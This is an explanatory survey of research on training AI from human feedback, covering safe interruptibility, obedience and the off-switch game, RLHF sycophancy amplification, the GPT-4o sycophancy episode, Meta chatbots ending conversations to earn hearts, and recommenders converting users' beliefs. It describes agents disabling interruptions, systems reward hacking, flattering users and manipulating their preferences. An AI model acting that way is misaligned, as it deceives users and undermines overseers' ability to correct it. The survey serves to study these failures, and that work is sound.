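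The trip has two steps. First the robot goes out, which earns nothing in itself. Then it either carries a box in, for 10, or comes back empty-handed, for 0. An interruption overrides the second choice and makes the robot come back empty-handed. Two standard algorithms, Sarsa and Q-learning, both estimate the total reward that will follow each action, and both use the basic update to move the old estimate towards a target. They use different targets:

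Sarsa: target = reward now + estimated value of the action actually taken next

Q-learning: target = reward now + estimated value of the best action available next

Sarsa and Q-learning both normally discount later rewards slightly, but that makes no difference here. Sarsa averages over what happened. Half the trips ended with a box and half without, so it values going out at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. That is less than the 6 for staying in, so the robot stays in. Q-learning values going out at 10, because carrying a box remains the best available second step however often the operator prevents it, so the robot keeps going out.

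As long as it rains half the time, the Q-learning robot will average 5 per trip, when it could get 6 indoors. Sarsa's choice is better if only the rewards count. Orseau and Armstrong accept this loss because they regard interruptions as external to the task. They want a robot that acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, since a robot that takes interruptions into account may learn to prevent them. But a robot that ignores interruptions also learns nothing from one that was meant as a lesson.

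The result depends on several conditions:

- **The interruption must replace the robot's own action.** If the operator instead picks the robot up while it is trying to carry a box, the robot records that carrying a box earned nothing on half its trips, and Q-learning also arrives at 5.
- **The robot must go on trying every action in every situation.** No interruption can therefore be completely certain to work. In one schedule that satisfies the proof, the chance that the stop button works after t steps is 1 − c/log t. With c = 1, it is still only 93% after a million steps.
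- **The task must be of a simple kind.** It must have a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and bounded rewards. The learning rate must shrink, but not too quickly.
- **The guarantee applies only in the long run.** Early interruptions may still bias what the robot does for a while.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a small simulated warehouse that breaks the first condition. A robot has to pass through a corridor where it has a 50% chance of being interrupted, which leaves it stuck until the run ends at step 100. It earns 50 points for reaching its goal and loses one point per step, so an interruption lowers its score by well over 100 points. The strategy with the highest reward is to take a short detour and press a button that disables the interruptions.

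Sarsa is easy to repair. During an interruption, the update should use an action that the robot picks by its own rule, not the one the operator forced on it. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether every learning method has a similar fix, including methods that adjust behaviour directly without estimating the value of each action. "On-policy" methods, which like Sarsa learn the value of the behaviour they actually carry out, also differ in how they handle overridden actions. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) shows that one generalisation of Sarsa ends up treating these actions as Q-learning does, while other on-policy methods do not.

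The guarantee can also fail when several systems learn side by side. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars down. He does not brake when Bob's car is close behind, for fear of a collision, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely. Adam can still brake, but he doesn't dare to when he needs to slow down for snow. This can happen even if each car uses an algorithm that is safely interruptible on its own, because Bob's car is learning from interruptions to Adam's car.

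El Mhamdi and colleagues replace the original definition with one suited to groups, which requires that, given the situation and the actions, what a system learns does not depend on whether anyone interrupted. Q-learning meets this standard if every car can observe what all the others do, but it can fail even in very simple games if each car sees only its own actions. The researchers propose that the cars signal interruptions and leave those moments out of their training data. Orseau and Armstrong had warned that removing interrupted episodes can itself introduce bias, but El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that, in their setting, each action in the remaining data leads to the same outcomes with the same probabilities as if nobody had interrupted. The method also protects Bob's car if Adam brakes maliciously to teach it bad habits.

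### Praise that depends on what came before

Ratings can mislead a system even when nobody intervenes, because people judge an action against what they have come to expect. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The workers rated each step on a slider from −50 (labelled with punishments) to 50 (labelled with rewards).

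The researchers had in fact scripted the dog's behaviour. In the first two rounds, some workers saw the dog walk straight through the green squares, others saw it take a safe but long detour, and the rest saw it take the shortest safe route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. The table gives the ratings for the first step of that round, which was identical for everyone.

| Dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean rating | Median rating |
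|---|---|---|
| Walked through the green | 9.8 | 24 |
| Took the detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Took the shortest safe route | −10.8 | −18 |

Earlier studies had found that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, possibly because they get tired. All the workers here had rated the same number of rounds, so tiredness cannot explain these results.

MacGlashan and colleagues model such ratings with a quantity called the advantage:

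advantage of an action = value of the action − average value of what the learner currently does

Suppose crossing the green is worth 0, the detour 6 and the shortest safe route 10. The detour then has an advantage of +6 for a dog that always crosses the green, 0 for one that always takes the detour, and −4 for one that always takes the shortest safe route. The signs match the ratings in the first and last rows of the table. The middle row fits less well, because people gave clearly negative ratings although the advantage is zero. Perhaps they were punishing the dog for failing to improve.

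When a trainer praises a new behaviour warmly, then less, and then not at all once it has become routine, the average rating falls. A learner that treats each rating as a permanent judgement of the action will misread this decline and may drop a behaviour that the trainer was happy with. TAMER, an older method, treats ratings this way, and MacGlashan and colleagues report that a robot using it unlearned a behaviour as a result. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), a survey, calls TAMER's interpretation of feedback "policy-independent", meaning that it does not take the learner's current behaviour into account.

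The alternative that MacGlashan and colleagues propose is called COACH. It uses each rating directly as an instruction to change:

change in the learner's parameters = learning rate × rating × (slope of the action's probability / the action's probability)

The slope shows which way to move the parameters to make the action more likely. A positive rating moves them that way, a negative rating moves them the opposite way, and a rating of zero leaves them unchanged, so the system keeps a behaviour after the praise stops. If ratings equal advantages, the method converges on behaviour that no small change would improve. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves convergence for a variant that spreads each rating over several recent actions.

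Spreading ratings out matters because people typically react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they mean to rate. MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to teach five behaviours to a wheeled robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds. Such a robot makes between 6 and 24 more decisions before the person reacts, and without an allowance for the delay, it would credit praise to the wrong ones.

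A drop in a chatbot's thumbs-up ratings after an update is similarly ambiguous. The answers may have become worse, or users may have stopped giving a thumbs-up to what they now expect.

### Learning from the next message

A chatbot user's next message usually contains more information than a rating. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* describes a way to train a model on these messages without ratings or a separate reward model. The method relies on the fact that a language model can often identify what was wrong with an answer after reading the user's reply.

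The method is called self-distillation because the model serves as its own teacher. After the user replies, the software goes back to the original answer and calculates the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) twice. The first calculation uses only the conversation up to that point. The second also includes the user's later reply in the prompt, marked as a future message. For each token,

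advantage = log(probability with the reply / probability without it)

Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. In one example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, receives a full sentence, and complains. Given the complaint, the extra words become less probable, so training discourages them. In another, a user asks for a more formal version of an email, and words such as "Hey" and "Just" receive large negative advantages. If the request lowers the probability of "Hey" from 0.20 to 0.02, the word's advantage is log(0.1) = −2.3.

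Irrelevant messages produce little change for the same reason. If the user's next message after the email is "What is 27 × 4?", it contains almost no information about how the email should have read. The two probabilities are therefore nearly equal, and the logarithm of their ratio is close to zero. A change of topic sometimes gave a slightly positive advantage, as if the user had mildly approved. That is often a fair guess, but it would be wrong if the user changed the topic because they had given up.

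The researchers trained several small models on about 14,000 real conversations from a collection that other researchers had filtered for signs of feedback, such as complaints and requests for revision. They also trained one model on the same number of unfiltered conversations. The table gives its benchmark scores.

| What the benchmark tests | Before training | Filtered conversations | Unfiltered conversations |
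|---|---|---|---|
| General answers, scored by an automatic judge | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Following precise instructions | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Hard mathematics and coding prompts | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The improvements are modest, but they came from replies that users had written for their own purposes, and the answers in the data came from older models. A smaller model initially scored 37.9 on the first benchmark, 18.9 after training only to imitate those answers, and 46.1 after self-distillation, so the benefit must have come from the users' replies. However, self-distillation lowered the small model's score on the hard prompts from 9.0 to 7.8. The researchers suspect that weaker models interpret replies less reliably. If so, the method is limited much as the robot arm was, because a model that misunderstands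 a complaint will train itself on the misunderstanding.

The method also adapts quickly to one person. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, an automatic judge preferred the adapted model to the original more than 85% of the time. When the researchers reversed another simulated user's preferences after 250 exchanges, the model soon reversed its behaviour.

This speed is a risk as well as a benefit. The paper acknowledges that the method "does not by itself distinguish between benign and adversarial learning signals". The method filters out irrelevant messages, but a hostile message can be relevant. If a user complains that the model should have answered a dangerous question, the complaint clearly shows what he wanted, and the update may be large. The paper suggests, but does not test, adding principles to the prompt that contains the user's reply so that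 the model interprets the feedback in light of them.

### When a robot should obey

Systems that discount some corrections may also resist corrections they need. The person who pushed the arm away had a good reason, and the robot gave her push little weight because it could not represent that reason. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) warn in *The Off-Switch Game* that many designs for rational agents give them strong incentives to avoid being switched off.

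Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, analyse what obedience costs. In their model a person knows what she wants and gives an order at each step. The robot sees her orders, estimates her preferences from them, and decides whether to comply. She makes mistakes, but costly mistakes are less likely than cheap ones. They define

autonomy advantage = average reward from the robot's choice − average reward from following the order

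A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero, so any gain requires some disobedience. Milli and colleagues prove that if the robot's model of the person is correct and it makes the best use of her past orders, its advantage is never negative, and it obeys every order only if she never makes a mistake. The gain comes from considering each order together with the earlier ones. Someone who has refused sugar forty times and presses the sugar button today probably pressed it by mistake. The more erratic the person is, the more the robot eventually gains by using its own judgement, although it also takes longer to learn what she wants.

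These results depend on the model being right. Milli and colleagues simulated robots whose models left out some of the features the person cared about. These robots disobeyed more than they should have, and could leave their owners worse off than complete obedience would have. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than they needed to be, but still did better than robots that always obeyed.

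A missing feature can lead a robot to disobey persistently. For example, a robot might judge actions by two features and have three actions available, which score −1, 0 and 1 on both. Whatever weights it gives the features, one of the extreme actions will do at least as well as the middle one. A person who orders the middle action must care about something else, but the robot cannot represent that, so it will keep overriding her however often she repeats the order.

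Milli and colleagues propose a test for this. The robot obeys its first few orders unconditionally (ten in their simulations) and checks, for each one, whether it would have chosen the same action if that had been the only order it had received. A robot that picks the preferences that best fit the order should nearly always agree, because with enough features, some set of preferences makes almost any order look sensible. If it often disagrees, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In simulation, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when they were not.

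A robot that chooses the best-fitting preferences also acts the same way whatever error rate it assumes for the person, because changing that rate only multiplies all its weights by the same number. The theoretically optimal robot, which also uses prior beliefs about what people want, lacks this protection. Both results assume that the person's mistakes are random. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that real people's mistakes are not, so a consistent misconception would also mislead the robot that chooses the best-fitting preferences.

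They conclude that robots should eventually decide when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience. This is largely compatible with the advice to learn less from a correction that the robot cannot explain, because obeying a correction and learning from it are separate decisions. Bobu and colleagues' arm gives way when someone pushes it, even if it then returns to its old path. The Q-learning robot comes in from the rain when the operator makes it, and goes out again next time. Both robots let the person decide what happens now, while limiting what the robots infer about later cases.

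The two groups' results differ on whether extra features help a robot. Milli and colleagues recommend too many features over too few, because extra features make a robot more obedient. For Bobu and colleagues, extra features also make it easier for the robot to find a false explanation, as with the laptop. A designer who errs toward too many features therefore gets a robot that tends to be more obedient, but can rely less on its confidence being low when it has misunderstood. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot could stop and ask a person what she meant when its confidence is low. But the robot that thought people were protecting the laptop was confident, so it would not have asked.

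## Feedback that rewards agreement over accuracy

Pooling many people's judgements removes random errors, but not an error that everyone shares. Suppose n people each score an answer, their independent errors have variance σ², and they all overrate the answer by the same amount b. The average of their scores then has

expected squared error = b² + σ²/n

With σ = 10 and b = 5, the expected squared error is 125 with one judge, 26 with a hundred, and still about 25 with a million.

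Training on feedback from people who prefer agreement can produce sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that judges were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. Developers often check raters by measuring how well they agree with one another, but raters who share a bias pass that check. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this point about working conditions, which can bias all the raters on a project in the same direction.

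### From biased comparisons to a biased reward

RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the two-stage recipe described earlier. Shapira and colleagues follow a bias through both stages. They take a prompt in which the user reveals a false belief and divide the possible answers into those that agree with it and those that correct it. The relative scores of the two groups depend on comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. If judges prefer the agreeing answer with probability P, the Bradley–Terry model explains this by a score difference of log(P/(1 − P)). The bias in the data is the average of this quantity over all such pairs:

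bias = average of log(P / (1 − P))

The reward gap is the mean score of agreeing answers minus the mean score of correcting ones. With unlimited data and judges whose choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, this gap equals the judges' bias toward agreement. Judges who prefer agreement 55% of the time create a gap of 0.2, and judges who prefer it 73% of the time create a gap of 1. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the judges only roughly, the bias must exceed a margin for error to guarantee a gap.

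Judges can prefer agreement in most comparisons without giving agreeing answers a higher average score. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds of winning are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.6 = −0.09, so agreeing answers score slightly lower on average because the few strong rejections outweigh the many mild preferences.

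People who hold opposite views can each reward answers that support them, and the reward model then learns to score agreement highly whatever the user believes. Shapira and colleagues suggest that judges might favour an agreeing answer because it seems kinder to the user or because they share the user's misconception. If shared misconceptions matter much, the bias should be strongest when people judge answers to their own prompts. The researchers leave this as a conjecture, but it is worrying for chatbot products, where the person who clicks thumbs-up on an answer is nearly always the person who asked the question.

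### How training amplifies the gap

In the second stage, training under the KL penalty takes the probability that the starting version (the base model) assigns to each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the answer's reward r. Shapira and colleagues write this factor as e^(βr). Their β is the reciprocal of the penalty weight called β earlier, so a larger β now means more optimisation pressure.

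Suppose 40% of the base model's answers agree with a user's false belief, and agreement earns one extra unit of reward. The odds of agreement start at 2 to 3 and training multiplies them by e^β, so the share of agreeing answers rises to 64% at β = 1 and 83% at β = 2. The table compares this with the result of a much weaker bias.

| β | Judges prefer agreement 55% of the time | Judges prefer agreement 73% of the time |
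|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 45% | 64% |
| 2 | 50% | 83% |
| 10 | 83% | over 99.9% |

A preference that is barely stronger than a coin toss can therefore more than double the rate of sycophancy if training pushes hard enough.

Real rewards vary within each group of answers, so Shapira and colleagues prove a more general result. Let g be any measure of behaviour, such as 1 for an answer that agrees with the false belief and 0 for one that does not. Then

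change in the average of g = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / average of e^(βr)

with both the covariance and the average taken over the base model's answers. Training increases a behaviour exactly when the behaviour goes together with a high value of e^(βr) before training starts. For a behaviour that an answer either has or lacks, this becomes

change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the share of base answers with the behaviour, m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among those answers, m₀ is the average among the rest, and Z is the average over all answers. In the example at β = 1, the change is 0.4 × 0.6 × (2.72 − 1) / 1.69 = 0.24, so the share rises from 40% to 64%.

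The factor p(1 − p) is small when the base model nearly always gives the same kind of answer. If only 1% of its answers agreed with the false belief, β = 1 would raise that to 2.7%. Shapira and colleagues' conclusion that a confident base model "effectively eliminates" the effect holds only when β is small. At β = 10, the same formula raises the share from 1% to 99.6%.

When β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the result simplifies to

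change ≈ β × p(1 − p) × reward gap

According to the mean-gap condition, sycophancy on a prompt rises under weak pressure if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones, and falls if they score lower.

Under strong pressure, the best-scoring answers matter more than the average. Suppose that agreeing answers always earn 1, while one correction in twenty earns 5 and the rest earn 0. Agreement has the higher average score, 1 against 0.25, and under weak pressure (β = 0.1) the share of agreeing answers rises slightly, from 40% to 41.6%. Under strong pressure (β = 1) it falls to 18%, because e^(βr) gives much more weight to the few corrections that score 5. Similarly, a few very highly scored pieces of flattery can become dominant even though corrections score better on average. A developer who checks only average scores could miss this.

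### How often rewards favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models have such gaps. They took factual questions and added either a user's mistaken guess or a follow-up in which the user doubts a correct answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that stuck to the facts. They scored all 128 with publicly available reward models trained on human comparisons, with sizes from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

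On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers that agreed with the user had the higher average score. This happened slightly more often when the user challenged an earlier answer than when the user offered a guess. The larger reward models did no better than the smaller ones.

A second experiment tested whether the gap predicts how optimisation changes sycophancy. It used best-of-N selection, which generates N answers and returns the one with the highest reward. If every agreeing answer outscored every correcting one, choosing from just four answers would raise the share of agreeing answers from 40% to 1 − 0.6⁴ = 87%. Sycophancy rose with N on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. A model was also more sycophantic after full reinforcement learning than before it.

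These results are stronger evidence for the direction the theory predicts than for the exact rate. The researchers produced the two groups of answers by giving a model different instructions, so the agreeing answers may also have been more encouraging in tone, and some of the gap may reflect a preference for that tone. Not all of the prompts contain misconceptions, as one asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. If 30–40% of prompts reward agreement, most of the others reward correction, so the same training can make a system less sycophantic on many questions.

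### The smallest penalty that stops the rise

Shapira and colleagues also derive a remedy. On prompts that contain a false belief, the developer subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing answer:

λ = (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀), or zero if that is negative

In the example, m₁/m₀ is e^β, so λ is 1 at every β. The penalty cancels the extra unit of reward, so the share stays at 40%. Of all models that are no more sycophantic than the base model, this one is closest in KL divergence to the model that unpenalised training would have produced, so it keeps as much as possible of what else the system learned from the reward.

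Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take too much computation, so they also describe a version with one λ for all prompts that contain false beliefs. This version keeps the average rate from rising, but the rate on an individual prompt can still rise. They did not test either version, but they point to an earlier experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

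Agreement is hard to detect in practice because users often imply a belief without stating it, and an answer can endorse that belief by omission. Any detector will make mistakes, and a system trained against it may learn to exploit them. The developer also has to know which beliefs are false, since penalizing agreement with true ones would teach the system to disagree with users who are right.

Removing the bias from the reward model has had mixed results. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how often five reward models sided with a user's wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that they otherwise judged correctly. The rate ranged from 11.7% to 86.9% across models and question sets. The researchers then suppressed the internal pattern that distinguished agreement from disagreement. This cut one model's rate from 36.5% to 16.0% on one set of questions, but raised another's from 75.6%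 to 88.7% on mathematics questions.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how sycophancy got into GPT-4o, a model behind the company's widely used ChatGPT. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, partly to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

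Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good. So did its A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while but had no pre-launch evaluation that tracked it. The company weighed the testers' impressions against the favourable results and launched the update because the users who had tried it seemed to like it. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

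The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

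OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the changes may have caused the sycophancy in combination. It believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also says that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers and likely amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. The common summary that thumbs-up ratings caused the episode therefore goes further than the evidence.

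Invented numbers show how a new signal can weaken an old one. Suppose the primary reward takes one point off a flattering answer, user ratings add two points, and the developer gives the ratings a weight w and the primary reward the remaining 1 − w. The total effect of flattery is

2w − (1 − w) = 3w − 1

Training reduces flattery when w is below 1/3 and increases it when w is above 1/3, even though the users and their ratings stay the same. This is because flattery lowers the score by 0.7 points at w = 0.1 but raises it by 0.2 points at w = 0.4.

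The episode also shows a weakness in testing with users. OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so the test relied partly on the same signal the training had rewarded. A version that had learned to earn approval would tend to pass. OpenAI concedes that the tests lacked the right signals to detect the problem, and says it is adding sycophancy to its launch checks.

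### Love reactions and goodbyes

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments at Meta that varied the weight given to user approval. The researchers measured approval by the heart emoji that people can attach to a message from the Meta AI chatbot, which only about one message in a thousand receives. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these "love" reactions, and combined it with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight given to love reactions, and tested each on at least a million prompts from live users.

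| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on love reactions | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages in the training data that contained "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The aggressive version exploited this by ending conversations that the user had not finished. When someone typed gibberish, it said goodbye, and it did so again when they typed more. This is reward hacking, which means gaining reward without serving the reward's purpose. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The replies became more cheerful, but the love reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so it did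 little to reward accuracy.

Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version and regard the moderate one as a healthy balance. The lower weight did less harm, but the table shows that goodbyes nearly tripled in the moderate version too, and that its helpfulness score fell.

### Four biases in user signals

A second Meta project reached a more cautious conclusion. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators, who compared pairs of answers by how engaging they were. The team also built models to predict what users would do, such as click thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes, and found four biases in these signals:

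- Users often skip the thumbs-up when the system asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer instead. A model trained on these ratings therefore prefers long answers to useful questions.
- Users tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the ratings reward flattery.
- The ratio of positive to negative ratings differs between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation. The model can predict a rating from the type of activity without judging the answer.
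- A user's mood earlier in the conversation affects the rating, so the latest answer gets credit or blame for what came before it.

More ratings would not remove any of these biases, since they come from when and why people rate.

The project also had a notable failure, version 12. Developers can estimate progress by how often a reward model rates the new version's answers above the old one's. Successful versions usually won 50–65% of these comparisons. Version 12 won 70.7% according to a reward model trained on user conversations, but only 43.7% according to one trained on internal conversations. In a seven-day live test, it barely changed the number of people who engaged with the characters (+0.05%) and reduced the amount they engaged by 2.9%. It also used far more emojis. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the system towards answers that the reward model could not score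 reliably. They now treat a win rate above 65%, or a large disagreement between the two reward models, as a warning.

After these findings, the team stopped optimising directly for user signals. They use predictions of thumbs-up and continued conversation only to help rank candidate answers, and the system learns to imitate the top-ranked ones. The four biases still affect the ranking, but they have less effect than under direct optimisation because the system only chooses among answers that existing models already produce and does not keep searching for new ones that exploit the biases.

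Version 12 is stronger evidence against over-optimisation in general than against thumbs ratings, because most of the reward came from annotators' comparisons. Some unwanted habits came from outside the reward. When the team hid emojis from the reward model, the average number in the system's answers still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the system copied the style of the conversations in its prompts. Meta also judged these versions mainly by engagement, so a version that flattered people and kept them talking could have counted as an improvement.

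### What ratings are good for

User ratings still contain information. OpenAI says in its account of the GPT-4o episode that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Han and colleagues found that new users who gave more thumbs-down ratings on their first day were less likely to be active a week or two later. A 10-percentage-point rise in the share of thumbs-down was associated with 7% lower odds of staying, while the same rise in love reactions was associated with 8% higher odds. These are correlations, and users may stay without benefiting, but ratings that were pure noise would not predict who stays.

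The love reward model also forecast user reactions well. Across ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained on love reactions, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in reactions from live users. Such a model can warn developers before a release that people will like an update less. Using it as the training target is riskier, because training then pushes the system toward answers on which the forecast is wrong. Both Meta teams kept user signals but limited their influence. Han and colleagues gave them a smaller weight, and Nie and colleagues used them only for ranking.

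### How much preference training is to blame

If preference training were the main source of sycophancy, models should be much less sycophantic before it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. Preference training comes after fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. Three tests measured whether the models abandoned correct answers, echoed users' opinions, or protected users' self-image when giving advice.

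In all nine combinations of model and test, the model's sycophancy score after fine-tuning was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. For one model's opinions, the largest increase, 11.7 points, came from a later stage that rewards answers a program can check. Fine-tuning also used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training.

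Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) studied 13 versions of open models in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. Every base model already deferred to a claim in the prompt, and deferred more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But the tendency to give up an answer when the user objects mostly appeared after later training.

These findings are consistent with the amplification theorem, under which training can raise or lower sycophancy depending on the reward. Yang and colleagues even found that, in all three model families, the preferred answers in the training data were on average more sycophantic than the rejected ones by an internal measure. But the findings do suggest that preference training often has a modest effect. They also show a limit of the minimal penalty, which only keeps sycophancy from rising above the base model's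 level. If that level is already high, most of the sycophancy remains.

The models in this study are small, and they learned from prepared comparisons of answers, not from live user ratings. Yang and colleagues also point out that larger models, which had already been through preference training, wrote many of the fine-tuning examples. Some of the sycophancy that appears early in a small model may therefore come from human approval of a larger model's answers.

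Recent measurements of commercial models show no steady decline in sycophancy. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, found that the mean sycophancy score rose from 1.43 for generation 2.0 to 1.83 for generation 2.5, then fell to 1.48 for generation 3.0. The scores for generations 2.0 and 3.0 do not differ significantly. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's automated audit gave Claude Opus 5.5 an average score of 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 1.77 for Opus 5, based on about 4,000 investigations of each model. Lower scores are better in both audits, but the methods differ, so the scores cannot be used to compare the two companies' models. Neither audit shows whether any improvement came from changes in how the developers use ratings.

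## Systems that learn to influence or avoid the feedback

A system that learns from ratings also affects them, because its actions change what users see, believe and want. It can therefore get better feedback without doing better work. It can influence the user to approve, for instance by persuading or deceiving her, or it can keep bad ratings out of the training data. Both can happen without anyone intending them, because training strengthens whatever behavior raises the recorded reward.

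### Why changing a user can pay

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, whose recommender can show him conspiracy theories. He dislikes them at first, so the first one earns −100. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and every later one earns 100. Leaving him alone earns nothing. If the system shows him conspiracy theories at each of H steps, its total reward is

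−100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100 × (H − 2)

A learner that looks three or more steps ahead therefore does best by converting him. The two versions of Bob disagree about whether it should, because the original Bob never wants to see such material, even if he would come to enjoy it, while the converted Bob always wants to.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person who has two possible sets of tastes and cannot return to the first. If the average reward per step is higher after the change than the system could achieve without it, then a learner that adds up the ratings of each moment will change the person's tastes, provided it plans far enough ahead. The initial loss of reward doesn't matter in the long run, because it occurs only once.

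Shortening a system's planning horizon removes some of these incentives but creates others. Clickbait gets a click now but reduces the user's trust later, so a system optimized only for the next click will favor it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

A developer could instead change which of a person's preferences, earlier or later ones, are used to score the system. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find flaws in all of them. If the person's final preferences determine the whole score, the system can raise it by making Bob a conspiracy theorist, even when it has only one step. Standard RLHF resembles this, because people compare answers after reading them, when flattery or false confidence may already have influenced them. If the person's initial preferences determine the score, the system may resist changes that he makes himself. If Bob had already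 been a conspiracy theorist when developers measured his preferences, the system would keep him one, and would pull him back if he lost interest.

The most cautious objective allows only behaviour that every version of the person would rate at least as highly as the system doing nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets that standard. This is a serious limitation, because people use tutors and therapy chatbots partly to change themselves.

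### Incentives that ordinary training hides

A system may have an incentive to change its users but not learn to act on it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call such an incentive hidden and show that a harmless-looking change to the training method can reveal it. In one of their tests, a learner plays a game against its own previous move, and the table shows the learner's reward.

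| | Previous move: cooperate | Previous move: defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate now | 0 | −1 |
| Defect now | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Defecting adds half a point to the learner's current reward but subtracts a full point in the next round. A learner that maximizes only its current reward should always defect. Defection is the desired result in this test, because a learner that cooperates is giving up current reward to improve its future circumstances.

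Ordinary learners did defect. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. With this loop, the learners often cooperated, although each still learned only from its immediate reward. Those that cooperated by chance made later rounds easier for themselves, so they scored well and the outer loop copied them. A company that trains a chatbot on immediate ratings, but keeps whichever version has the most satisfied users a month later, has built a similar outer loop.

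In a simulated news service, the outer loop made predictions of users' clicks more accurate but also changed users' interests more. The simulation assumes that showing people an article raises their interest in its topic, so it is evidence only that the training method affects how far interests drift. Krueger and colleagues also tried moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that each one's investment would benefit another. This mostly worked in the game but failed in the news service.

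### A chatbot trained on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when developers train a language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already had safety training. They used language models to play the users and rate each conversation from 1 to 10. The highest-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.

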